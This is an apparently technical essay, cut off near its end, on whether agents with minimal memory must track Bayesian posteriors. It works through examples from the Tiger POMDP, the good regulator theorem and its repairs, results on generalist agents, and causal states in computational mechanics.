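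Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm queries a planner for actions only when the table needs them, then checks the finished controller against the safety goal. In their example, a robot crosses a small grid and sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot must stay safe with a probability above 0.7. The first controller has one state and always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid in four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The algorithm uses this failure to find a longer continuation to test. The next controller has four states and moves right only three times before it turns, which meets the safety requirement.

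The same idea works for a neural network policy whose behaviour we can only sample. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that merges two histories when a statistical test finds no difference in the network's later actions.

Some observation sequences may be impossible. Bork and colleagues mark these as "don't care", which lets them merge more states. The smallest controller may then no longer be unique, because one history can be compatible with two states that are incompatible with each other.

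### Histories with equal posteriors

In every infinite-horizon discounted problem, some optimal policy depends on the history only through the posterior. The smallest controller for any policy with this property merges all histories that have equal posteriors.

To see why, take two histories with the same posterior b. The policy takes the same action a after both. The next posterior depends only on b, a and the next observation, so if the same observation follows both histories, their posteriors are equal again. The policy then takes the same action again, and so on for any sequence of observations. The two histories are therefore equivalent. (If the number of steps is fixed, the argument applies to histories of the same length.)

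The memory state of the smallest controller is therefore a function of the posterior, so it may contain less information than the posterior but not more.

In the plain Tiger problem, the agent reaches only five posteriors, one for each value of d from −2 to 2, and the controller has one state for each. The optimal policy involves no ties, so every optimal five-state controller must group histories this way. A limit of exactly five states therefore forces claim 2, that memory groups histories exactly as the posterior does. Neither optimality alone nor a limit on program length forces this.

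A looser memory limit doesn't force it either. Three bits allow eight states, three more than the agent needs, so it could use one of the extras to separate "left, right" from "no growls". The limit does rule out more wasteful policies. The agent that lets the first growl decide which ear it uses, for example, has to remember the ear as well as d. It needs eleven states, one for the start and five for each ear.

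Designers may also have a reason to provide more memory than an optimal policy needs. Lusena and colleagues searched for good finite-memory policies in ten small problems, using local search, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. To their surprise, the searches were more likely to find a policy of optimal value when they had this extra memory. An agent found this way may well have states that a smaller controller would merge.

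### Forgetting what makes no difference

Memory no longer matches the posterior once the lamp in the next room is added to the problem. Suppose the lamp is permanently on or permanently off, and at each step the agent hears a click or silence, which indicates the lamp's state with 80% reliability. The posterior now covers four combinations of tiger and lamp. It depends on d and also on e, the number of clicks minus the number of silences.

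After 100 steps, e has 101 possible values. Together with the five values of d, that makes 505 possible posteriors, and the number keeps growing. The controller ignores the clicks and still has five states. Its memory state gives the probability that the tiger is on the left but no information about the lamp. A limit of five states makes the agent forget the lamp, so claim 2 is now false.

This kind of forgetting is also useful in planning. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* describes the problem as a network of separate variables, which lets an algorithm ignore irrelevant distinctions while it searches for a policy.

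Merging can also occur within a single relevant variable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe each state of their controllers as a region of posteriors. All posteriors in a region call for the same action, and after the same observation they all move to the same next region. An agent does not need to distinguish between slightly different posteriors that never lead to different actions.

How many histories an agent can merge depends on which differences between them count. The Myhill–Nerode construction compares the actions that one policy would take after each history. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, instead compares later observations for a whole family of controllers, such as all those with at most a given number of memory states. Two histories are equivalent if every controller in the family would face the same probabilities of future observations after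 both. Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives the unique smallest history-based model that predicts observations correctly for the whole family.

Nixon's test would keep the lamp's histories separate, because earlier clicks change the probabilities of later ones. The merged model exactly preserves expected reward if the agent's reward depends only on its observations and actions and the controllers may use a clock. In the Tiger problem, reward depends on the hidden state, so only an approximate bound applies, and Nixon notes that the bound is vacuous for this problem.

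Nixon also counted the groups for the Tiger problem over ten steps, using controllers with a single memory state. The 2,047 histories fall into 56 groups if each controller must repeat one action throughout, and into 1,024 if an external clock lets the action change from step to step.

With repeated actions, there is one group for each value of d at each length from 0 to 9, which makes 55, and one more for all the complete histories, which have no future to predict. The posterior groups histories the same way when the agent only listens. With a clock, the controller may have opened a door between two growls, so the earlier growl gives no information about where the tiger is now. The order of the growls then matters, and only the complete histories merge.

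The second figure is so large because Nixon's histories list observations but not actions. A history that included actions would show which growls still count. So the 1,024 groups don't indicate how much memory an agent needs to play the game well.

### One controller for many sensors

The posteriors that match the Tiger controller's five states depend on how reliable listening is. To see how far they can vary, suppose listening is right with probability q and the agent opens a door once it has heard k more growls from one side than from the other.

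When it opens a door, it is right with probability

p = q^k / (q^k + (1 − q)^k)

which is also its posterior at that moment. Each growl moves the lead towards the tiger's true side with probability q and away from it with probability 1 − q, so the lead drifts by 2q − 1 per growl on average. By the end, the average lead towards the true side is kp − k(1 − p), or k(2p − 1). The average number of growls before the agent opens a door is therefore

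N = k(2p − 1) / (2q − 1)

One round takes N + 1 steps. It costs 1 for each growl, and opening the door brings 10 with probability p and −100 otherwise. Over many rounds, the average reward per step is

(−N + 10p − 100(1 − p)) / (N + 1)

At the usual accuracy of 0.85, this comes to about −3.75 for a lead of one, 1.08 for a lead of two and 0.98 for a lead of three. Repeating the calculation for other accuracies gives the following ranges:

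| Accuracy of listening | Best lead | Memory states | Posterior for the chosen side when a door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.754 to 0.840 | 3 | 7 | 0.966 to 0.993 |
| About 0.840 to 0.962 | 2 | 5 | 0.965 to 0.998 |
| Above about 0.962 | 1 | 3 | Above 0.962 |

The same five-state controller is optimal for any accuracy from about 84% to 96%. Depending on the accuracy, the posterior that the tiger is on the left can range from 0.965 to 0.998 in the state where the controller opens the right door, and from 0.84 to 0.96 in the state where it has heard one more growl from the left than from the right. Someone who had only the controller, and knew it was optimal, could infer only that the accuracy is between about 84% and 96%.

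The tightest budget therefore forces claim 2 in the plain Tiger problem, but it doesn't force claim 3, that the agent holds the posterior's numbers and updates them by Bayes' rule. Doing without the numbers can be an advantage, because the posterior depends on the model, which Sinha and Mahajan list as one of its drawbacks. An agent that believes its hearing is 90% accurate when it is 85% accurate will compute the wrong posteriors, but an agent that counts growls until one side leads by two will still play optimally.

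An agent with a less reliable sensor needs more memory, because it must count to a larger lead. The exact lead also depends on whether rewards are discounted or averaged per step. At 65% accuracy, the lead of five that Kaelbling and colleagues found for discounted rewards takes eleven states. A lead of six, which takes thirteen states, gives the highest average reward per step.

### When the smallest memory is not a function of the posterior

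The Myhill–Nerode construction finds the smallest controller for a given policy, but another policy for the same task may work with a smaller one. In an example from Bork and colleagues, a robot that doesn't know where it is must reach a goal in a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. A policy computed from posteriors moves right three times and then down forever, which takes at least five states. A search through small controllers found one with three states, which moves right once and then alternates between right and down.

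An agent with limited memory can therefore use fewer memory states by choosing a suitable policy. In some problems, the optimal policy that uses the least memory acts differently after some histories that give the same posterior.

In one example game, cue steps and answer steps alternate, starting with a cue step. At every step, the agent names 0 or 1 and then sees a new random bit. At an answer step, it earns 1 if it names the bit it saw at the preceding cue step. It earns nothing at cue steps.

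An agent can play this game perfectly with two memory states by remembering the last bit it saw and naming that bit at every step. It is always right at answer steps, and its choice doesn't matter at cue steps.

The posterior has three possible values: C before a cue step, A0 before an answer step where the right answer is 0, and A1 before an answer step where it is 1. The agent knows how the game started, so it can always tell from its history which kind of step comes next. After an answer step the posterior is always C, because the bit the agent has just seen won't affect any later reward.

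The two-state agent remembers that bit anyway. It can be in either memory state when the posterior is C, so its memory is not a function of the posterior. Its memory doesn't determine the posterior either, because the posterior may be C or A1 when the agent remembers a 1.

Another two-state controller that played perfectly, with a memory that depended only on the posterior, would need different memory states for A0 and A1 because they call for different answers. C would then have to share a state with one of them.

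Suppose C shares a state with A0, and the agent then sees a 1. If the posterior was C, it becomes A1, so the controller must move to the state for A1. If the posterior was A0, it becomes C, so the controller must stay in the shared state. The update rule cannot do both, because its inputs, the memory state and the observation, are the same in each case. If C shares a state with A1 instead, the same conflict arises when the agent sees a 0. A controller whose memory is a function of the posterior therefore needs three states.

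This doesn't contradict the result about equal posteriors, which applies to policies that depend on the history only through the posterior. The two-state agent's policy isn't one of them, because at cue steps it names 0 after some histories and 1 after others, even though the posterior is C every time. This makes claim 1 false, but the agent loses no reward because the two actions are tied.

The memory saving depends on that tie. Suppose the agent could also stay silent, and naming a bit at a cue step slightly reduced its reward. An optimal agent would then have to stay silent at cue steps and name the right bit at answer steps. That takes three actions and so three memory states, one for each posterior.

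Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent with a finite-state controller can have the same posterior at two different times but be in different internal states. Merging states can often remove this difference if the controller has more states than it needs, but in the cue-and-answer game even the smallest optimal controller is in different states at times when the posterior is the same.

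### Clocks and bits

The conflict also disappears if the agent has a clock that doesn't count towards its memory. The update rule can then differ between cue steps and answer steps, and two states are enough for a memory that depends only on the posterior and the time.

Nixon's larger family of controllers has a clock of this kind, which doesn't count toward the memory limit. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) shows that policies which repeat a cycle of rules can earn more reward than the best policy with one fixed rule and the same memory. A longer cycle isn't always better. A cycle of four rules can do at least as well as a cycle of two by repeating it twice, but a cycle of three may do worse because it can't always reproduce the cycle of two.

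The three-state agent, whose memory follows the posterior, uses more states than the two-state agent but stores less information on average. To an observer who knows the time, the two-state agent's memory always reveals 1 bit about what the agent has seen, namely the last bit shown. The three-state agent's memory reveals 1 bit before an answer step and nothing before a cue step, which averages 0.5 bits.

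The difference comes from the phase of the game, which the three-state agent tracks and the two-state agent ignores. If the observer doesn't know the time, the phase also counts, and the three-state memory has an entropy of 1.5 bits, against 1 bit for the two-state memory. So a limit on memory favours the posterior in this game if it applies to information about the past at a known time, but not if it applies to the number of states.

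### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

Someone who thinks an optimal agent must have beliefs can reply that an observer may still interpret the two-state agent as having them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret any agent this way if it keeps its situation within acceptable bounds.

They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings. Let x be the agent's internal state and y the environment's state. An observer chooses a set G of acceptable pairs (x, y). The agent is a good regulator if G contains some non-empty set R that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer then ascribes the following belief to an agent in state x:

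ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

This belief is a list of the environment states that the agent takes to be possible, without any probabilities.

For the lists to count as beliefs, they must change sensibly with new evidence. The list for the agent's next internal state must include every environment state that the agent's action would produce from a state on the current list, except those ruled out by the sensor reading. It may also include other states, so the agent is free to forget. This condition holds automatically because the pair never leaves R. Since R lies inside G, the agent meets its goal in every possibility on the list.

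The interpretation works for the cue-and-answer game if the environment's state includes the whole future sequence of bits, which makes the game deterministic. When the two-state agent remembers a 1, its list is "either this is a cue step, or it is an answer step and the right answer is 1". If it then sees a 0, both possibilities lead to the list for remembering a 0.

In this game, the observer can also assign probability ½ to each of the two possibilities. The agent's memory then follows Bayes' rule exactly for someone who never learned whether the game began with a cue step or an answer step and who doesn't see the rewards. The two-state memory is therefore the posterior of a less informed agent. The three claims are about the posterior given the actual agent's history, which determines the phase.

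In general, an agent needs very little for the interpretation to apply. Virgo and colleagues point out that it applies even to a doorstop, which has one internal state and no sensors. The ascribed belief may be a complicated set of environment states, but it never changes. They also stress that the beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the agent, because another observer might choose a different goal or a different set R and so ascribe different beliefs.

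Leaving out probabilities weakens the idea further. In the Tiger problem, the tiger could still be on either side after any number of growls. A belief that only listed the possible sides would therefore be the same in all five controller states, even though the agent needs the differences between those states to play well.

Because this interpretation is available for every good regulator, it cannot distinguish agents that track a posterior from agents that don't, so it supports neither claim 2 nor claim 3. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose ascribed beliefs would change as clues came in and reflect what the detective knows about the case. They would like a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation and keep the rest, but they do not try to develop one.

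## When many possible tasks force memory to match the posterior

An agent that only has to avoid the tiger can forget whether the lamp in the next room is on. If someone might later offer it a bet on the lamp, it has to remember the clicks too. Each extra task can force the agent to distinguish histories it could otherwise merge. If the tasks are varied enough, an optimal agent with minimal memory must merge two histories exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

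The argument for this grew out of attempts to repair a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. A system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z). The entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, even if nobody wants it. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that counts as successful because it reliably heats a room to 350°F.

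A successful regulator never takes two actions in the same state if they lead to different outcomes. In an example of Harwood's, the system has three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome z₁, but in the third it tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to z₁ and one that leads to z₃. The outcome is z₁ with probability 5/6 and z₃ with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produces z₁ instead, the entropy falls to zero. The general proof works the same way, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy.

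A successful regulator may still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". The simplest successful regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state, which they call a model. They accept that other regulators may be equally successful without being models in this sense.

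This conclusion is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A lookup table from states to actions is a function of the state, so it counts as a model. So does a regulator that takes the same action in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Requiring the regulator to be simple removes needless randomness from its actions, but doesn't limit its memory or the length of its program. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state, so there is no uncertainty for a posterior to describe.

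### From states to posteriors

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) first changes two of these assumptions. The regulator sees only some data X, which may leave the state uncertain, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. It can then choose the best action for each value of X separately. Two values that give the same posterior over S lead to the same decision problem, so an action that is best for one is best for the other. If an optimal regulator doesn't vary its actions needlessly, its action is therefore a function of the posterior. This is claim 1 for a single decision, with a simplicity requirement that rules out arbitrary choices between tied actions.

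Wentworth wasn't sure the result also held for minimising entropy. That case is harder because the overall entropy depends on all the regulator's choices together, so the best action for one value of X may depend on what the regulator does for the others. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that the result does hold, even when chance affects the outcome.

The proof uses the fact that a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than at least one of them. Suppose two values of X give the same posterior, but the regulator responds to them with actions that lead to different distributions of outcomes. The overall distribution is then a mixture of the two the regulator would get by using the first action for both values or the second action for both values. At least one of these has lower entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. If the two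 actions lead to the same distribution, using both adds unnecessary complexity.

Harwood stresses that these theorems are about behaviour, not structure. They show that a good regulator acts as if it computed the posterior and then threw the data away, but a table from data to actions can act the same way.

### Remembering for an unknown game

To say something about structure, Wentworth added a memory and a second signal. Events now happen in this order:

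1. The agent receives data X about a hidden state S.
2. It computes a memory M from X and loses the data themselves.
3. A signal Y tells it which game it is about to play. Y carries no information about S.
4. It chooses an action using only M and Y, and its payoff depends on the action, the hidden state and the game.

When the agent decides what to remember, it doesn't yet know the game. Wentworth's theorem states that M must group the possible data exactly as the posterior does if four conditions hold:

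1. The agent makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in more than one batch, so the agent has to keep what it needs from the first batch until it acts.
3. Keeping information is costly, so M contains as little information as possible while still allowing optimal play.
4. For any two values of X that give different posteriors, there is at least one possible game in which the best action differs.

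The proof has two directions. First, different posteriors cannot share a memory state. Suppose x and x′ give different posteriors but lead to the same memory. By condition 4, some game has a different best action for each. The agent sees the same memory and the same signal in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both and must sometimes fall short of the best payoff in at least one. This contradicts condition 1. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal policy is unique. With ties, the separating game has to leave the two posteriors with no best action in common.)

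Second, if x and x′ give the same posterior b, a minimal memory must map them to the same state. The expected payoff of action r in game y is Σₛ b(s) u(r, s, y) in both cases, where u is the average payoff for that action, state and game. The same actions are therefore best in every game, and the agent loses nothing by merging x and x′. M determines the posterior by the first direction, so the entropy of M equals the entropy of the posterior plus the entropy of M given the posterior. A minimal memory reduces this last term to zero, so the posterior also determines M.

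Together, the two directions give claim 2, because the games prevent the agent from merging too much and the penalty on memory prevents it from merging too little.

Condition 4 can be satisfied for any collection of posteriors. If two posteriors differ, they give some state s different probabilities, say 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the agent chooses between a bet that wins a prize if the state is s and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability 0.45. It should take the ticket under the first posterior and bet on s under the second. A set of games that includes such a choice for every pair of posteriors satisfies the condition.

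Adding possible tasks also removes the exception in the cue-and-answer game, where two memory states are enough for three posteriors because the agent's choice at cue steps doesn't matter. Suppose that at any step the agent might instead have to say whether it is at a cue step or an answer step. Every pair of posteriors now requires different actions in some possible task, so no two can share a memory state. The agent needs three states, and if it has exactly three, each must correspond to one posterior.

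With a single fixed task, however, an agent can discard much of the posterior, as the smallest controllers for the Tiger problem with a lamp showed. The forum post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a model of the possible outcomes is enough to maximise expected utility, but that an agent needs to predict only the utility. In a reply, Wentworth fully endorsed this view of Conant and Ashby's theorem and "at least somewhat" endorsed it for the repaired version.

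### Three readings of a hidden bit

A small example shows how the grouping depends on the games. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent gets three independent readings of it, each correct with probability 0.8, so there are eight possible histories. Each of the two histories with three equal readings has probability 0.26, and each of the six mixed histories has probability 0.08. Remembering the exact history takes 2.76 bits on average.

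As with the growls in the Tiger problem, the order doesn't affect the posterior. Only the number of 1s matters, so there are four possible posteriors, with an entropy of 2.0 bits.

Now suppose that the agent may have to choose between betting that the bit is 1 and a lottery for the same prize. It should bet when its posterior is higher than the lottery's chance of winning. The table gives the best choice for three lotteries:

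| Readings | Probability | Posterior that the bit is 1 | Lottery that wins with probability 0.1 | Lottery that wins with probability 0.5 | Lottery that wins with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 0s | 0.26 | 0.015 | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery |
| One 1, two 0s | 0.24 | 0.2 | Bet | Lottery | Lottery |
| Two 1s, one 0 | 0.24 | 0.8 | Bet | Bet | Lottery |
| Three 1s | 0.26 | 0.985 | Bet | Bet | Bet |

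If the only possible lottery is the one at 0.5, the agent is in effect guessing the bit, so it needs to remember only which reading was more common. That takes 1 bit of memory. If the lottery may be at 0.5 or 0.9, the agent must also separate three 1s from two. It needs three groups, or about 1.5 bits, but can still merge posteriors of 0.015 and 0.2. If the lottery may also be at 0.1, the agent must separate those too. All four rows now differ, so the minimal memory matches the posterior.

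Histories can share a memory state when their rows match, as with the smallest controllers, but the columns are now games instead of future observations. When every best action is unique, the resulting memory is never finer than the posterior, and it is as fine as the posterior only if condition 4 holds.

### Where the numbers are

Wentworth concluded that the memory must store exactly the posterior. The forum author paulom (2023), in *Natural Abstraction*, objected that this is only partly true. The memory and the posterior group the data in the same way, but the labels of the memory states are arbitrary. Two worlds with different posteriors can produce the same groups and so the same optimal memory. Recovering the posterior probabilities therefore requires knowing both the memory and the agent's strategies, meaning what it does in each game in each memory state.

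For example, if each of the three readings were correct with probability 0.7, the four posteriors would be about 0.073, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.927 instead of 0.015, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.985. The groups would be the same, because the posterior would still depend only on the number of 1s. Every accuracy between 0.5 and 1 gives these four groups, so we can learn almost nothing about the posterior's values from the groups alone.

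With three lotteries, the strategies add only a little information. Let the accuracy be q. After three 1s, the agent should choose the bet over the lottery at 0.9 if q³/(q³ + (1 − q)³) is above 0.9, which requires q to be above about 0.675. After two 1s and a 0, the posterior is q, so the agent should choose the lottery at 0.9 if q is below 0.9. The other choices follow by symmetry or put no further limit on q. The same groups and bets are therefore optimal for any accuracy from about 0.675 to 0.9. Someone who knew the groups and bets could infer only that the posterior after three 1s was between 0.9 and about 0.9986.

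More lotteries narrow the range. If the agent might face a lottery with any chance of winning from 0 to 1, its choices reveal the exact chance at which it stops betting, which is the posterior. This is why paulom accepts that an agent able to play every game optimally must, as a whole, model the posterior. But that knowledge can be precomputed or built into the strategies instead of coming from the data, while the memory holds an arbitrary label.

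Claim 3 therefore still doesn't follow, although a rich set of games comes closer to supporting it than the Tiger problem did. The Tiger counter needs only a rule for when to open a door, but an agent that faces lotteries of every size needs a switching point for each memory state. The shortest way to store its strategy is probably to list those switching points, such as 0.8 after two 1s and a 0. The agent would then contain the posterior's values, but it could still count the 1s and look up one of four stored numbers, without ever applying Bayes' rule.

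### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Wentworth's theorem assumes perfect play, but Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves similar results for agents that do well on average. Each task is a bet on a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and a set of possible observation sequences. The agent bets for or against its future observations falling in that set. Its regret is one minus the ratio of its chance of winning to the best possible chance.

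Suppose the agent's memory merges two histories. After the first, some test succeeds with probability at least ½ + m, and after the second, with probability at most ½ − m. The best bets are opposite, but the agent must bet the same way in both cases, or mix its bets in the same proportions. Its average regret over the two histories is then at least c/2, where

c = 4m / (1 + 2m)

For example, suppose an agent merges two histories just before it sees the hidden bit. The posterior probability that the bit is 1 is 0.2 after the first history and 0.8 after the second. Here m = 0.3, so c = 0.75 and the average regret is at least 0.375. If the agent always bets on 1, it has no regret after the second history. After the first, it wins with probability 0.2 when it could have won with probability 0.8 by betting on 0, so its regret is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The average is therefore 0.375. Tossing a coin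 gives a regret of 0.375 after each history, so the average is the same.

The bound shrinks in proportion to how often such cases arise. If they make up a tenth of an evaluation, the agent's average regret is at least 0.0375. An agent with lower regret therefore merges histories that call for opposite confident bets in less than a tenth of the evaluation.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ordinary goals instead of bets. The agent acts in one of several domains, which differ in how actions affect the world, and it is not told which one. Suppose near-optimal behaviour in two domains passes through the same state, but the good actions there are completely different. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both domains, the distribution of its memory at that state must differ between them.

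They measure this by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of memory states. If the agent always reaches the shared state at step t, a wrong action there costs at least g, and the agent's total regret in each domain is at most ε, the distance is at least

1 − 2ε / (γ^t g)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, t = 10, g = 1 and ε = 0.06, the distance is at least 0.8, and it can never exceed 1. But if some action is good in both domains, the theorem doesn't force any separation, because the agent can take that action without knowing which domain it is in.

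Yamin and colleagues' standard of near-optimality is strict because it compares the agent with one that knows the domain from the start. In their test environment, a corridor leads to a fork, and the controls for up and down are swapped in one of the two domains. The corridor gives no clue about the domain, so any agent has to guess on its first visit to the fork and cannot meet the theorem's standard there. The researchers could not identify the domain from their trained networks' memories at that point. After the networks had tried one arm and come back, the researchers could identify it with at least 97% accuracy from the memories of the networks able to use their history. The theorem therefore applies where an agent can learn about its domain before it has to act on that knowledge.

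### Minimality and the lookup table

A lookup table with one row per history passes both tests. Each history has its own memory state, so no two histories that need opposite bets share one, and Nayebi's lower bound on the table's regret is zero. Its memory can also have a completely different distribution in each domain. Good performance on many tasks therefore requires memory to preserve certain distinctions, but doesn't limit how many others it can preserve.

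Nayebi assumes an upper limit on what memory distinguishes rather than deriving one. On every test, each history is labelled "bet for", "bet against" or, if the probability is within m of ½, "too close to call". A memory is minimal if it merges all histories that have the same labels on every test. If two agents have minimal memories and their regret tends to zero, their memories agree up to recoding. The proof also requires that any two histories whose labels differ on any test call for opposite confident bets on at least one test.

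The agents then agree on a grouping, but it may still be coarser than the posterior. In the three-reading example, if the only tests are even bets on the bit and m = 0.3, both agents remember only the more common reading. They merge posteriors of 0.8 and 0.985 because the same bet is best at either posterior.

Minimality thus plays the same role here as in Wentworth's theorem. A varied set of tasks rules out memories that are too coarse, and minimality rules out those that are finer than the tasks require. The tasks then determine how much of the posterior's grouping the memory keeps.

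### Even bets and graded bets

Nayebi proves that the posterior's numbers can't always be recovered from even bets, no matter how many different events the bets cover. The proof uses a small POMDP with a hidden bit that is 0 with probability r, where r is more than ½. After its first move, the agent sees that bit at every step forever, whatever it does. Any set of future observation sequences contains the run of 0s, the run of 1s, both or neither, so its probability is r, 1 − r, 1 or 0. The best choice is always to bet for the set if it contains the run of 0s and against it otherwise. These choices are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so even perfect answers to every even bet can't distinguish between the two values.

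Bets at even odds are more informative when observations are noisy. Suppose the sensor in the three-reading example keeps producing readings, and the agent can bet on the next three all being 1. The bet wins with probability 0.504 if the first three readings were all 1s, and 0.411 if one of them was a 0. An optimal agent would bet differently in the two cases, so it could not merge them. But 0.504 is barely above one half, and Nayebi's bound on the average regret from merging the two cases is only about 0.008, so a slightly imperfect agent could still merge them.

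Graded bets are more effective. Instead of betting for or against an event, the agent chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery, as in the three-reading example. With K lotteries, spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the proportion of them that the agent turns down in favour of the bet is an estimate of the event's probability. For instance, with lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent with a posterior of 0.8 prefers the bet to eight of the ten. Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

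2δ + 1/(4K²)

where δ is the agent's average regret on these bets. If δ is zero, ten lotteries give a typical error of at most 0.05. A regret of just 0.01 raises this to 0.15, and using more lotteries could not bring it below about 0.14. With a single lottery the limit is 0.5, which is no use beyond showing which side of ½ the probability is on.

Nayebi shows that, under stronger assumptions, an observer can also use graded bets to estimate the matrix that determines how the agent's predictions should change after each action and observation. The assumptions are that predictions for a finite set of core tests obey a linear update rule, and that the observer can question the agent after enough different histories.

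An observer makes these estimates from the agent's answers alone, so a lookup table that gave the same answers as an agent applying Bayes' rule would yield the same probabilities and matrices.

Yamin and colleagues make the stronger assumption that one can estimate the value of every action from the memory, for a set of extra goals that act as tests of the next state. They prove that the memory is then enough to approximately predict the effects of each action in the agent's present situation. Without the extra goals, a memory that separates two domains need not contain this information. For example, a single bit meaning "the controls are swapped" would be enough to choose an arm at the fork.

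### How varied tasks are, and how minimal memory is

As the number of readings grows, the condition that some game separates each pair of posteriors quickly becomes demanding. With ten readings instead of three, there are eleven possible posteriors. After ten 1s the posterior is about 0.999999, and after nine 1s and a 0 it is about 0.999985. Only a lottery whose chance of winning lies between those two numbers can separate them directly, and an agent that chooses wrongly loses at most 0.000014 of a prize. Few environments contain such games, and fewer still would make the mistake harmful enough for learning or evolution to correct it. The number of posteriors also grows with the number of readings, so no fixed amount of memory is enough if the readings continue indefinitely.

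A game whose rewards depend on the hidden state also needs someone, or something, that responds to that state to settle the bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, studies goals of this kind and notes that an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has done so. This is common enough in nature, since an animal can eat something poisonous without ever finding out what it was. Nayebi's tests avoid the problem because they concern only observations, but they require the agent to be able to place a bet that has no effect on the world, which few natural tasks allow.

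A reader of Wentworth's post proposed a weaker version for neural networks. The training tasks may not separate every pair of posteriors, but as training continues, a network should store all and only the information that has mattered to its performance so far. Wentworth called this basically correct, and added that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully working out which parts of the network correspond to the data, the memory and the second signal. Under this proposal, a network trained on many tasks would have a memory close to the posterior for the parts of the world that those tasks depend on, but it would still discard information about the lamp if no task involved it.

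The "only" in that proposal is harder to defend than the "all", because it requires memory to be minimal. Real agents usually have some spare capacity and, as in the Tiger problem, they lose no reward by using it to keep distinctions they don't need.

Penalizing memory use would stop this, since merging two histories with equal posteriors reduces what the agent must store without making its play worse. But the penalty also encourages the agent to merge histories whose posteriors are only close. Suppose the three lotteries are equally likely. Merging posteriors of 0.015 and 0.2 saves half a bit of memory, but the agent loses an average of 0.022 of a prize when it faces the lottery at 0.1, or about 0.007 of a prize per game overall. If the penalty is more than about 0.015 of a prize per bit, merging is better. Wentworth's conditions avoid this trade-off by requiring optimal play and using the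 memory penalty only to choose between memories that allow it.

An agent without enough memory for all four groups has to choose which tasks to do badly. With three memory states, it can play perfectly against any two of the three lotteries but not all three, so the best grouping depends on which lotteries it expects to face. paulom notes that, in general, once memory is too small to keep everything relevant about the hidden state, no single grouping of a given size is best for every possible task.

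## Memory for prediction and memory for generation

An agent that may face any bet on the hidden state needs a memory that groups histories as the posterior does. Now suppose the agent takes no actions and never bets on hidden states, but must always be able to give the correct probability of every possible sequence of future observations. The smallest memory for this task is also unique, but it can be coarser than the posterior. An agent that only has to generate a realistic future, without giving probabilities, can sometimes need much less memory.

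### Causal states

Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every future observation sequence. A sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever has three causal states, one for each position in the cycle, because what comes next depends only on the position.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic for predicting a process. They define a memory as any function of the process's past, and call it sufficient if it leaves no more uncertainty about the future than the whole past does. They measure a memory's size by its entropy. The entropy of the causal states is the statistical complexity of the process, which for the repeating sequence is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

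The proof has four steps:

1. Causal states are sufficient. All the histories in one causal state give the same forecast, so an agent that knows the causal state can predict as well as one that knows the whole history.
2. No sufficient memory merges histories from different causal states. If it did, its forecast would be a mixture of two different forecasts, and a mixture has more entropy than its parts have on average. (Harwood's theorem about regulators uses a similar fact.)
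3. The agent can therefore work out the causal state from any sufficient memory. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so no sufficient memory is smaller than the causal states.
4. If another sufficient memory has the same finite entropy, it contains nothing beyond the causal state. It is then a recoding of the causal states.

Histories of probability zero are an exception, since an agent can group them in any way without affecting its forecasts.

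Löhr (2010), in *Models of Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes and Associated Complexity Measures*, extended the result to memories that choose their state partly at random. Histories from different causal states must still lead to separate sets of memory states, so randomness cannot make a sufficient memory smaller. *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes* (2018) notes that, among finite predictive models, causal states minimise both measures of size, the entropy and the number of states. In the cue-and-answer game, however, the two measures favoured different memories.

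### What the theorem assumes

The agent has to predict the whole future. If it had to predict only the next symbol of the repeating sequence, it could sort histories into just two groups, "next is 0" and "next is 1", which have an entropy of 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield accept that causal states are optimal only for the hardest task, predicting futures of every length.

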